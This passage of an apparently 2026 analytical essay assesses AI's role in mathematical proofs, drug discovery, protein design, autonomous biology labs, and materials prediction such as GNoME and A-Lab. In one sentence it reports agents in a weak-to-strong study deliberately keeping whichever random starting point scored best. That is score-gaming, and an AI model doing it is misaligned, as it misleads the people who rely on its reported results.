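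*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses in October by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The improvement is too small to be useful in practice. For a billion numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method is no slower in other respects. The result matters for theory because researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were also hard.

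Claude discovered the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. After Claude found one that worked, they simplified the algorithm, strengthened it and derived further results, and Claude verified the main ones in Lean. Theory that people had already built made the discovery much more valuable. To show that dozens of problems were hard, researchers had linked them to 3SUM and shortest paths, and because of those links the new algorithm now gives faster methods for many of them.

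In November, AI settled a question that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The question concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 grid, each is a sum of more than six billion terms. A shortcut makes the determinant easy to calculate, but nobody had found one for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that there is none, which complexity theorists write as VP ≠ VNP.

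An internal Anthropic model proved the conjecture, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, 23 November. The Anthropic proof shows that calculating the permanent with additions and multiplications takes at least about 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. This grows faster than any fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that it is still far below the roughly 2^n steps the best known method takes. Two independent proof checkers accepted the proof, although Anthropic said on release that no human mathematician had checked it.

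Experts disagree about how original the proof is. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua said in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that a human mathematician would never have thought to use the tools the model chose. But Shashua runs a company that also uses AI to solve mathematical problems, and at least one of the tools is familiar. Aaronson calls diagonalization, which both proofs use in their final stage, "the oldest trick in the book". The proofs seem to be original in how they prepare the problem so that diagonalization works.

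They also disagree about what comes next. The best-known open question in the field is whether P equals NP, which asks roughly whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), argues that the new technique can't handle the full power of ordinary computers, so this question remains far out of reach for people and machines. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. He based this on the pace of recent results and gave no technical reason.

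That pace has continued:

- On 23 November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas, which they then verified and simplified.
- On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and that no method can lower this exponent. Many experts had expected the answer to be 2. Software has checked part of the proof, according to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.
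- Researchers at Google and the University of Illinois used Gemini 4 Carbon to prove a 1957 conjecture in three dimensions: eight smaller copies of any convex solid are enough to cover it. The model found the proof with very little human help and a second AI system translated it into Lean, according to Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026).

### What a discovery costs

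An attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, is one of the few AI research results with a published cost. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so the attack reduces that work by far more than half. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

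At $100,000, perhaps a cryptographer's annual salary, a result that two years of review had missed is cheap. But that figure leaves out the researcher's time and any failed attempts on other systems. Failures can greatly raise the cost of a discovery. Chaudhuri and colleagues put the cost of their Erdős work at a few hundred dollars per problem. If each of their 353 attempts cost $300, for example, the nine solutions cost about $12,000 each.

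The Navier–Stokes proof took far more effort. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they ran for a combined total of about a hundred years. Few universities could afford a search on that scale, so even if AI research costs less than human research, the most difficult discoveries may be possible mainly for AI companies.

### What a proof leaves out

Mathematics involves posing questions, choosing definitions, explaining results and connecting them to other theories, as well as proving theorems. Of the six stages of research, AI now does much of the designing, building and running in these projects, while people do most of the deciding and much of the communicating.

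The Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov told Nakanune.ru that AI only solves problems that people have already posed, and that nobody yet knows whether it could pose its own. The record so far supports him, since Riemann, Valiant and others posed these questions long before AI could work on them. But companies have good reason to demonstrate their AI on famous problems, so the record is weak evidence that AI can't find new ones. In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made progress on a related question instead.

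AI may also prove a result without identifying its full significance. In early December, outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, found that an OpenAI model's proof in complexity theory also settled a harder problem than the one OpenAI had set, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*.

Choosing definitions matters most where nobody agrees on what to prove. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told Head Topics that the Yang–Mills proof had a fixed target, a known strategy and a way to verify every line. A quantum theory of gravity has none of these, and physicists would first have to choose the right principles.

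Mathematicians are divided over how much a proof is worth if nobody understands it. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, was "super excited" by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge himself admits that he has not mastered all the mathematics in the proof. Eugenia Cheng denies that the proof is mathematics at all. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering.

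Aaronson is much more enthusiastic. He compares the moment to Galileo first pointing a telescope at the stars, and expects a "whole new continent of mathematical truth", though he accepts that people may need years to understand the solutions. Cheng's objection is persuasive if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, but someone who needs to know whether an encryption method is secure can use a theorem without understanding its proof.

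Explaining proofs may not remain human work for long either. Anthropic's model wrote a 70-page paper to accompany its proof of Valiant's conjecture. When the Yang–Mills committee released only the Lean code, other groups used AI agents to turn it into readable documents, starting within hours by Woit's account. People still did much of the simplifying for 3SUM, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of the Riemann proof. Nobody has yet shown that an AI-written explanation can give specialists the same grasp of a proof that size.

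Even if mathematicians keep a role, others may stop paying for it. The mathematician Hannah Fry, whom The Week also quotes, asks how a university could justify funding a department if AI advances knowledge faster and more cheaply. Nestor Guillen of New York University replies that people will go on solving problems, just as they go on dancing and writing poetry. He is probably right, but he is defending mathematics as something people enjoy, and they could go on enjoying it even if AI made all the discoveries anyone needs.

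### Why laboratories are different

Mathematics suits AI because a wrong proof wastes only some computing time, and the system can start another attempt immediately. A failed experiment may use up materials and several weeks, so a laboratory can't sustain thousands of failures for each success. It would also struggle to produce training data on the scale of AlphaProof's 80 million statements.

Proof checkers are also far more reliable than experiments. A drug can appear to work in a small study by chance, and a system that tries many drugs and keeps the best result will tend to select the lucky ones. The agents in the weak-to-strong study did this deliberately when they kept whichever random starting point scored best. An invalid proof can't pass Lean by luck, so more attempts only improve the chance of finding a valid one.

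Better reasoning will still help laboratory scientists design experiments and analyse the results, but it can't replace a measurement that nobody can make. Kevin Goldstein, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told Head Topics that the best mathematicians and theoretical physicists will probably be machines within five years. But he thinks a unified theory of quantum gravity is highly unlikely in the near future, because experiments can't easily reach the energies needed to test one.

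## Biology and medicine, from hypothesis to treatment

A drug has to be tested in cells, then in animals and finally in people, and most candidates fail at one of these steps. No program can verify a drug the way Lean verifies a proof. AI has made it much faster to come up with candidates, but it is less clear that they are better, which probably matters more to patients.

### The route from target to patient

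Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs until patients struggle to breathe. Software from Insilico Medicine analysed data from patients' tissue, picked out a protein called TNIK as the target for a drug to act on, then generated and refined molecules to block it. In Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, the drug's developers describe their mid-stage trial as the first of a drug that AI designed against a target that AI identified.

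This work took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. Rentosertib then entered Phase 1 trials in 2021. According to Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster*, the Phase 3 trial began recruiting in September 2026 and should finish collecting its main data in late October 2029. Even if nothing goes wrong, testing the drug on people will take about eight years, roughly five times as long as discovering it.

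The table shows the usual route. The failure rates in trials and at approval cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*. They include drugs that companies dropped for commercial reasons. The trial lengths are US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

| Step | What AI does now | Usual length | Candidates that fail |
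|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target, designing and testing molecules | Suggests targets, designs molecules, plans some experiments | 4–5 years | No reliable count |
| Animal tests | Predicts which molecules will be toxic | Often many months | Most |
| Phase 1: 20–100 people, mainly for safety | Helps to set up trials, find patients and handle data | Several months | 53% |
| Phase 2: up to several hundred patients, for signs that the drug works | The same, and predicts which trials will succeed | Several months to 2 years | 72% |
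| Phase 3: 300–3,000 patients, compared with the alternative | The same | 1–4 years | 45% |
| Approval | Contributes analysis to some applications | About a year | 8% |
| Manufacture | Searches for cheaper recipes | Preparation overlaps with trials | No reliable count |

Even at their longest, the three phases add up to only about seven years. But clinical development took 10 years on average in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Much of the difference is time between trials, when companies decide whether to continue and prepare the next study. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that these gaps grew by three months in 2025. AI could perhaps shorten them without any new science. The Applied Clinical Trials article recommends this, though its author is an executive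 at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies and would profit from selling such services.

Animal tests poorly predict what happens in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* examined 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries and found that only 20% had led to human trials for the same or a related use. Of 83 drugs that reached human trials, regulators had approved three as new drugs for the use tested, and another four with caveats. AI can remove some bad candidates before this stage. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a program called PrOCTOR that, given one toxic drug and one safe one, ranks them correctly about 83% of the time. That accuracy is useful for choosing between molecules but far too low to replace a safety test.

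### Predicting and designing proteins

Many drugs work by fitting into a protein, so chemists want to know the protein's shape. Determining one in the laboratory could take years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's chemical sequence. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Kohli (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, calls protein folding a "root node" problem, one on which much other research depends. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how a protein binds to a small molecule such as a drug, far more accurately than the programs chemists used before.

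In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Blekhman quotes Hassabis's description of AlphaFold as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That figure greatly exaggerates how far biology advanced, because nobody would have done most of this work by hand, as with the 800 fixes that Claude made at Anthropic. It is too early to look for an effect on drug approvals, because most drugs that began with an AlphaFold prediction would still be in development.

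Newer models both analyse and design biological sequences. The start-up Radical Numerics used one to alter a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, so that it would attack an infection that antibiotics could not treat. IBTimes UK's *Could AI Kill Superbugs?* reports that a mixture of these phages eliminated a patient's bacteria in a dish, and that one patient has received the treatment. The company has not disclosed how the patient fared. It says AI can cut the design work to days, but making, purifying and testing the phages takes additional time.

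### Hypotheses that held up in the laboratory

In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two systems that propose biological hypotheses: Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse. Each is a team of agents that generates hypotheses, proposes experiments and refines its ideas based on the results. The developers of both systems intend a scientist to stay involved throughout, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

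A small test at Stanford University compared Co-Scientist's drug choices with a human expert's. The geneticist Gary Peltz was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Co-Scientist proposed three, and Peltz chose two that were prominent in the literature. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked scarring in live human liver cells, while neither of Peltz's did. The best, a cancer drug called vorinostat, blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring.

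This is a good reason to study vorinostat further, but weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses drugs better than Peltz does. If two of the five drugs were going to work no matter who picked them, there would be a 30% chance that both were among the AI's three by luck.

Experts also tested Co-Scientist's ideas for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells. They chose five of its 30 highest-ranked proposals, and three of the five drugs killed leukaemia cells, according to *AI co-scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery*. The experts deserve part of the credit for choosing those five, and nobody knows how the other 25 would have done. Co-Scientist also correctly explained how microbes become resistant to antibiotics, but human researchers had already proposed and confirmed the same explanation.

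Robin worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. It suggested helping certain retinal cells clear away debris and proposed drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs, and Robin analysed the results and recommended what to try next. *Robin* (2025) reports that ripasudil was the most potent drug they tested. Scientists had already suggested drugs of this class for the wet form of the disease, but not for this effect in the dry form. Robin therefore connected existing findings in a new way, which could help patients even though it was not a big conceptual step. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes both systems' hypotheses as "largely straightforward".

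Robin also needed more human help than this account suggests. Its data analysis was reliable only when experts wrote careful instructions for it. A commenter on Blekhman's essay noticed that the laboratory also changed the experiment Robin had proposed, substituting cells and test materials that were quicker to obtain.

By July 2026 there was no verified case of an agent making a new discovery and confirming it by experiment from start to finish, according to *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026). Adam, a robot that King and colleagues described in 2009, may be an exception. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits it with the first fully autonomous cycle of forming and testing hypotheses, though only in a narrow, highly structured area of genetics. Co-Scientist and Robin cover far more of biology than Adam did, but they can't carry out experiments.

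FutureHouse has since introduced a system called Kosmos. Early users estimated that it does six months of research in a day, but METR's trial with software developers is a good reason to be sceptical of such estimates.

### Letting a language model direct the experiments

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots carry out experiments. They aimed to make proteins more cheaply in a mixture of cell contents, without growing living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, and software rejected any that the robots could not prepare. The robots made the rest, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next batch.

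A GPT-5-driven autonomous lab tested more than 36,000 mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis over six rounds, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). The best mixture cost 40% less than the previous record. SynBioBeta reports ingredient costs of $422 per gram of protein, down from $698. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the mixtures also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

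Like the agents that did well on safety research, GPT-5 had the advantage of a numerical score for every attempt. It could also fail thousands of times, because each attempt used only a tiny amount of material. Some of the improvement came from human research, since GPT-5 began to beat the previous record only after it received a computer, a web browser and relevant papers. OpenAI tested only one protein, and people still handled the chemicals and improved the laboratory procedures.

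The result is mainly useful for research and may not carry over to manufacturing. OpenAI notes that yields depend on the oxygen supply and the shape of the container, both of which change with scale. A company would have to repeat some of the search in much larger containers, where each attempt costs more.

### From advice to laboratory skill

An AI that plans experiments well may still be of little help to the person doing them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks without human guidance, such as keeping cells alive and copying DNA.

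Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The difference was not significant, and nine successes in total were too few to detect a moderate benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but a very large one is unlikely.

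Some of the trouble came from bad advice, as the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they also needed to see how to do things.

Models have improved a lot since mid-2025 and would probably give fewer wrong answers. It is less clear that they would be better at teaching manual skills, though laboratory robots could make those skills less important. The trial is also weak evidence about drug companies, whose staff already have the skills these novices lacked.

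### AI-designed drugs in trials

Insilico's Phase 2a trial of rentosertib included 71 patients at 22 sites in China, who took a placebo or one of three doses of the drug. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98.4 ml in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fallen by 20.3 ml in the placebo group, according to BiopharmaTrend's *AI-designed TNIK inhibitor shows lung function gains in IPF*. The result is promising but far from conclusive, because each group had only about 18 patients and the trial was designed mainly to test safety. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that led patients to stop treatment, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

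The evidence is much stronger for zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In two Phase 3 trials, 33.4% and 25.2% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 0.7% and 1.1% on placebo and 2.9% and 4.3% on apremilast, an older pill, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, which acts on the same protein. The FDA is expected to decide on approval in early 2027.

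Because that rival was already on sale, zasocitinib is evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target, but not that they can find new targets. People also disagree about whether to call it an AI drug, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

The same disagreement extends to the question of whether the FDA has already approved an AI-designed drug. In September 2026 it approved lirafugratinib for a bile duct cancer. Relay Therapeutics discovered the drug using a platform that combines laboratory experiments with computation, including machine learning. AIAIAI.FYI does not count it, and in November still listed no approved drug that AI had discovered or designed.

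Some AI-discovered drugs have also failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cites Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get past an early trial.

Success rates across many drugs are more informative than individual cases. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports an early count in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase 1 and four of ten in Phase 2. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a Phase 1 success rate of 75% for AI-enabled drugs in more recent data on small companies. Heffernan cites a similar figure, 77.8%, from an analysis of 129 drugs. All three Phase 1 rates are well above the industry's 47%.

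Phase 2 results are less encouraging. Roland found that AI-enabled drugs did about as well as those of similar companies that did not use AI. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a success rate of 45% for AI companies and 29% for the whole industry. Both could be right, since they use different comparison groups, but the samples are small. For instance, four successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

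*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible reason for the pattern. Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether the body tolerates it, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules with suitable properties. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. Another explanation, which *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes to Bender and colleagues, is that AI companies mostly work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If so, part of the advantage in Phase 1 comes from choosing easier projects.

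In most of the programmes Roland examined, AI designed a molecule for a target that people already knew. The Phase 2 results are therefore mainly a test of people's choice of targets, and neither explanation implies that AI is bad at finding them.

### What instant discovery would save

Suppose a drug takes twelve years to reach patients, four of them for discovery. Even if AI made discovery instant, the other eight years would remain, so faster discovery could shorten the wait by at most a third. For rentosertib, AI has already saved about three of the four years.

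The gain would also happen only once. Each drug would arrive four years earlier, but after an initial surge, the number of new drugs per year would return to its previous level unless companies tested more candidates or fewer failed. Testing more candidates requires more patients, and enrolment for a trial already took 16.3 months in 2025.

A lower failure rate would increase the number of new drugs without any extra candidates. Multiplying Norstella's success rates gives:

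0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.067

So 6.7% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market. In the next table, only the first two rates change.

| Scenario | Succeed in Phase 1 | Succeed in Phase 2 | Approved drugs per 100 candidates | Phase 2 programmes per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 47% | 28% | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Phase 1 as in Roland's AI group | 75% | 28% | 10.6 | 7.1 |
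| Phase 2 rate doubled | 47% | 56% | 13.3 | 3.5 |
| Both | 75% | 56% | 21.3 | 3.5 |

The higher Phase 1 success rate produces more drugs from the same number of candidates, but companies still need seven Phase 2 programmes for each success. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would halve that number. This matters for costs because later trials are larger and failures account for about 75% of the cost of developing a drug, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*.

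The drug industry's history also suggests that faster discovery is not enough. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has halved roughly every nine years since 1950, even though laboratory tools improved enormously. Part of the decline may reflect harder problems, as Norstella points out that companies now attempt new diseases and have to compete with better existing treatments. But if AI only lets companies make more molecules for poorly chosen targets, the decline could continue.

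### Decades of biology in a few years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He treats intelligence as one input among several, and expects adding more of it to have limited benefit when experiments are slow, data are scarce or people impose rules. This is partly why he forecasts a tenfold speed-up rather than a thousandfold one. But he also expects AI to find ways around many of these limits, and argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly.

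Better drug candidates can make the trials themselves faster, because a larger benefit can be detected with fewer patients. In a typical trial with two equal groups, each group needs roughly 16 ÷ d² patients, where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. If d is 0.25, each group needs about 256 patients. If a better drug raises d to 0.5, 64 are enough. The FDA approved lirafugratinib based on a trial of only 116 patients with no comparison group, because the cancer responded in 46% of them.

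But small trials miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, a trial of 116 people has an 11% chance of including at least one such case, while a trial of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Regulators may accept this risk in a drug for a deadly cancer, but they are much less likely to accept it in a pill that healthy people take for decades.

Fifty years of medical progress also includes several generations of treatments, and researchers use the trials of one generation to design the next. If each generation needs eight years of trials, only one fits into a decade, however many drugs companies test at once. Biologists might make 50 years' worth of discoveries in that decade, but patients would not receive 50 years' worth of new treatments unless trials became much shorter.

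Blekhman thinks forecasts like Amodei's neglect the steps that determine how long research takes. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. Recruiting volunteers can take years, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. In some studies the first useful result comes only after the animals have aged. If reading papers and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

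This calculation assumes that the other 95% stays the same. A better hypothesis could spare a laboratory a series of failed experiments, along with the mice and months they require. Blekhman's argument holds for an AI that does the same research faster, but it is much weaker against an AI that chooses better experiments. Amodei's forecast depends on the second kind of AI, and the Phase 2 results do not yet show that it exists.

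Some delays are easier to remove than others. Blekhman describes a start-up called Capable, which says it can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform uses AI to design drugs. The company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and keeps vets on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory, not from AI. That seems correct, but a company has much more reason to reorganise when AI keeps supplying it with molecules to test. Waiting for a disease to progress is harder to avoid. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial will take about three years to show whether the drug protects patients' lungs.

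## Materials science and laboratories run by machines

A new battery material does not need years of trials in patients, so AI could in principle speed up materials science more than medicine. Software now predicts stable compounds far faster than any laboratory can test them. But chemists still have to make each material and identify what they have made, and AI's best-known results in the field have had problems at both steps.

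### Discovery as search

There are about 7.7 million ways to choose four of the 118 elements, before considering their proportions or how the atoms are arranged. Arrangement matters a great deal, since diamond and the graphite in pencils are both pure carbon. The main catalogue of known inorganic crystals has only about 200,000 entries, according to Leeman, Liu and colleagues in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). A chemist may produce one or two new materials in five years, the materials scientist Basita Das says in Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (2026).

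The economics paper *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models this kind of research as a search. A predictive model estimates each candidate's chance of success, and the laboratory tests the candidates in order, starting with the most promising. It stops when one succeeds or when the next candidate's chance is too low to justify the cost of a test.

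Suppose a laboratory has ten candidates whose test results are independent. Each test costs $50,000 and a success is worth $1 million, so a test is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 5%. The table compares a chemist who cannot tell the candidates apart with one who has a good predictive model.

| | No way to tell them apart | Good predictive model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success for each candidate | 10% for all ten | 50%, 30%, and 2.5% for the other eight |
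| Candidates worth testing | 10 | 2 |
| Chance that the search succeeds | 65% | 65% |
| Average number of tests | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected profit | $326,000 | $575,000 |

The ten chances add up to 100% in both columns, so the gain in the second comes entirely from knowing which compounds have the higher chances, not from having better compounds.

In this example, better prediction cuts the tests needed for each success from 10 to about 2.3, but even a perfect model could not cut them below one. After that, only faster or cheaper testing would speed up discovery. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI may not appear unless laboratories also invest heavily in testing. In *AI in Science* (2025), they identify the cost of making and measuring samples as the bottleneck in materials science.

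Candidates also differ in how much a success would be worth. A 10% chance of $10 million and a 50% chance of $2 million have the same expected value, but the laboratory should test the riskier candidate first, because a $10 million success would make the other test unnecessary. A search that ranks compounds only by how likely they are to exist will tend to favour small variations on known ones instead.

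Companies may also have commercial reasons to prefer small variations. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between combining similar ideas and combining very different ones. In the model, AI at first encourages firms to combine very different ideas. Under some conditions, however, once AI does enough of the research, rivals replace each invention so quickly that a big, risky one is no longer profitable, and firms return to smaller steps. The result is theoretical, and the paper does not test it on materials companies.

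### GNoME's predictions

Google DeepMind's GNoME, from 2023, is the largest search of this kind. It predicts whether a crystal is stable, meaning that no mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms has lower energy. A physics simulation of one crystal often takes days. GNoME is trained on the results of earlier simulations and gives an estimate much faster.

Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, announced 2.2 million new crystals, of which 380,000 were stable. The two figures differ because stability is judged against a list of rival compounds. According to the research paper, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, all 2.2 million were stable compared with the compounds in an existing database, the Materials Project, but only 381,000 were still stable once GNoME's own predictions were added to the list. The paper notes that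 future discoveries could displace some of these too.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined the predictions and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024), they chose ten of the stable structures at random and found that each was essentially the same as the structure of a known crystal. Ten is a small sample, but if only 70% of the entries had such a match, all ten would have one about 3% of the time. More than 18,000 entries also contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are too scarce for most uses.

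Their most serious objection is to how GNoME arranges atoms. Terbium and samarium, for example, are so alike that in a real crystal they are almost always mixed at random across the same positions. The simulations behind GNoME describe matter at absolute zero and in small repeating blocks, so they put each element in a fixed place. A known disordered crystal then looks like a new, ordered one with lower symmetry.

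This seems to have happened on a large scale. The four most common symmetry types among GNoME's stable structures account for about a third of those structures, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for about 1% of entries. A difference this large is hard to explain unless many of the predicted arrangements are wrong.

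Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the paper's claims and had deliberately looked for known structures with different elements swapped in. This is a reasonable defence of the method, since a small chemical change can greatly alter a material's properties. Pure silicon, for example, conducts electricity poorly, but adding traces of other elements makes it the basis of modern electronics. The defence does not answer the objection about disorder, however, because a compound whose atoms do not stay in the predicted positions is not a new variant.

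Aykol (2024), in a Google DeepMind presentation, counted 736 of GNoME's predicted materials that laboratories had already made, about 0.2% of the stable list. The presentation also described chemists who used GNoME's stability estimates to guide the synthesis of new chlorides. The chlorides are better evidence that GNoME helps with discovery, because a compound made independently shows only that the prediction was right.

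### One cycle of a self-driving laboratory

A self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, is meant to close this gap. The table shows one cycle in a laboratory that makes inorganic powders.

| Step | What the laboratory does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Software picks a target compound and a recipe similar to published ones | The target may be a known compound described differently |
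| Synthesise | Robots weigh, mix and heat powders | Powders clump and stick, or react only partly |
| Measure | An instrument fires X-rays at the product and records the angles at which they scatter | Impurities add their own signals to the pattern |
| Interpret | Software compares the pattern with the one expected from the target | A mixture of known compounds may fit just as well |
| Choose the next experiment | If there is too little of the target, software changes the recipe | An earlier misreading sends the search in the wrong direction |

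Biologists can often dispense liquids with standard equipment, but solid powders are harder for robots to handle. Powders are also harder to purify, because many products do not dissolve and are difficult to separate.

An impure sample can be misleading. Suppose a chemist wants the compound X₂YZ but the reaction produces equal amounts of two known compounds, XY and XZ. A test of the whole sample would show two parts X to one part Y and one part Z, the same composition as X₂YZ. The X-ray pattern should reveal the mistake, but only if somebody compares it with the patterns of XY and XZ. Some compounds have such similar patterns that even this comparison is not enough.

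When everything works, faster testing changes how a laboratory should search. In the example with two promising candidates, testing both at once always takes two tests, while testing them one after the other takes 1.5 on average but can take twice as long. If a test lasts months, a laboratory may prefer to run both at once. Agrawal and colleagues show that faster testing favours working one at a time, because the laboratory can stop as soon as something succeeds. An unlikely compound from a little-explored area may also be worth testing, because the result will improve later predictions.

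Robots also record all their failures, which chemists seldom publish. Lauren Walters, a materials scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told Dairaghi that such records will "absolutely revolutionize the field". They would help with the shortage of training data, as long as the laboratory has correctly identified what it made.

### The dispute over A-Lab

The best-known test of the whole cycle took place at Walters's institution, Berkeley Lab. *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (Berkeley Lab, 2023) said A-Lab could process 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as a person. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described how A-Lab combines robots with simulations, machine learning and recipes from the literature. According to Chemistry World, the lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days, and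 its developers reported that it made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, or 71%.

Leeman and colleagues examined each product and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought it had misidentified most of its products and correctly identified a smaller number that were already known. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds that A-Lab had mistaken for the ordered ones it was trying to make. Its software looked for signs of the target compound but did not adequately check whether known compounds could explain the same X-ray pattern.

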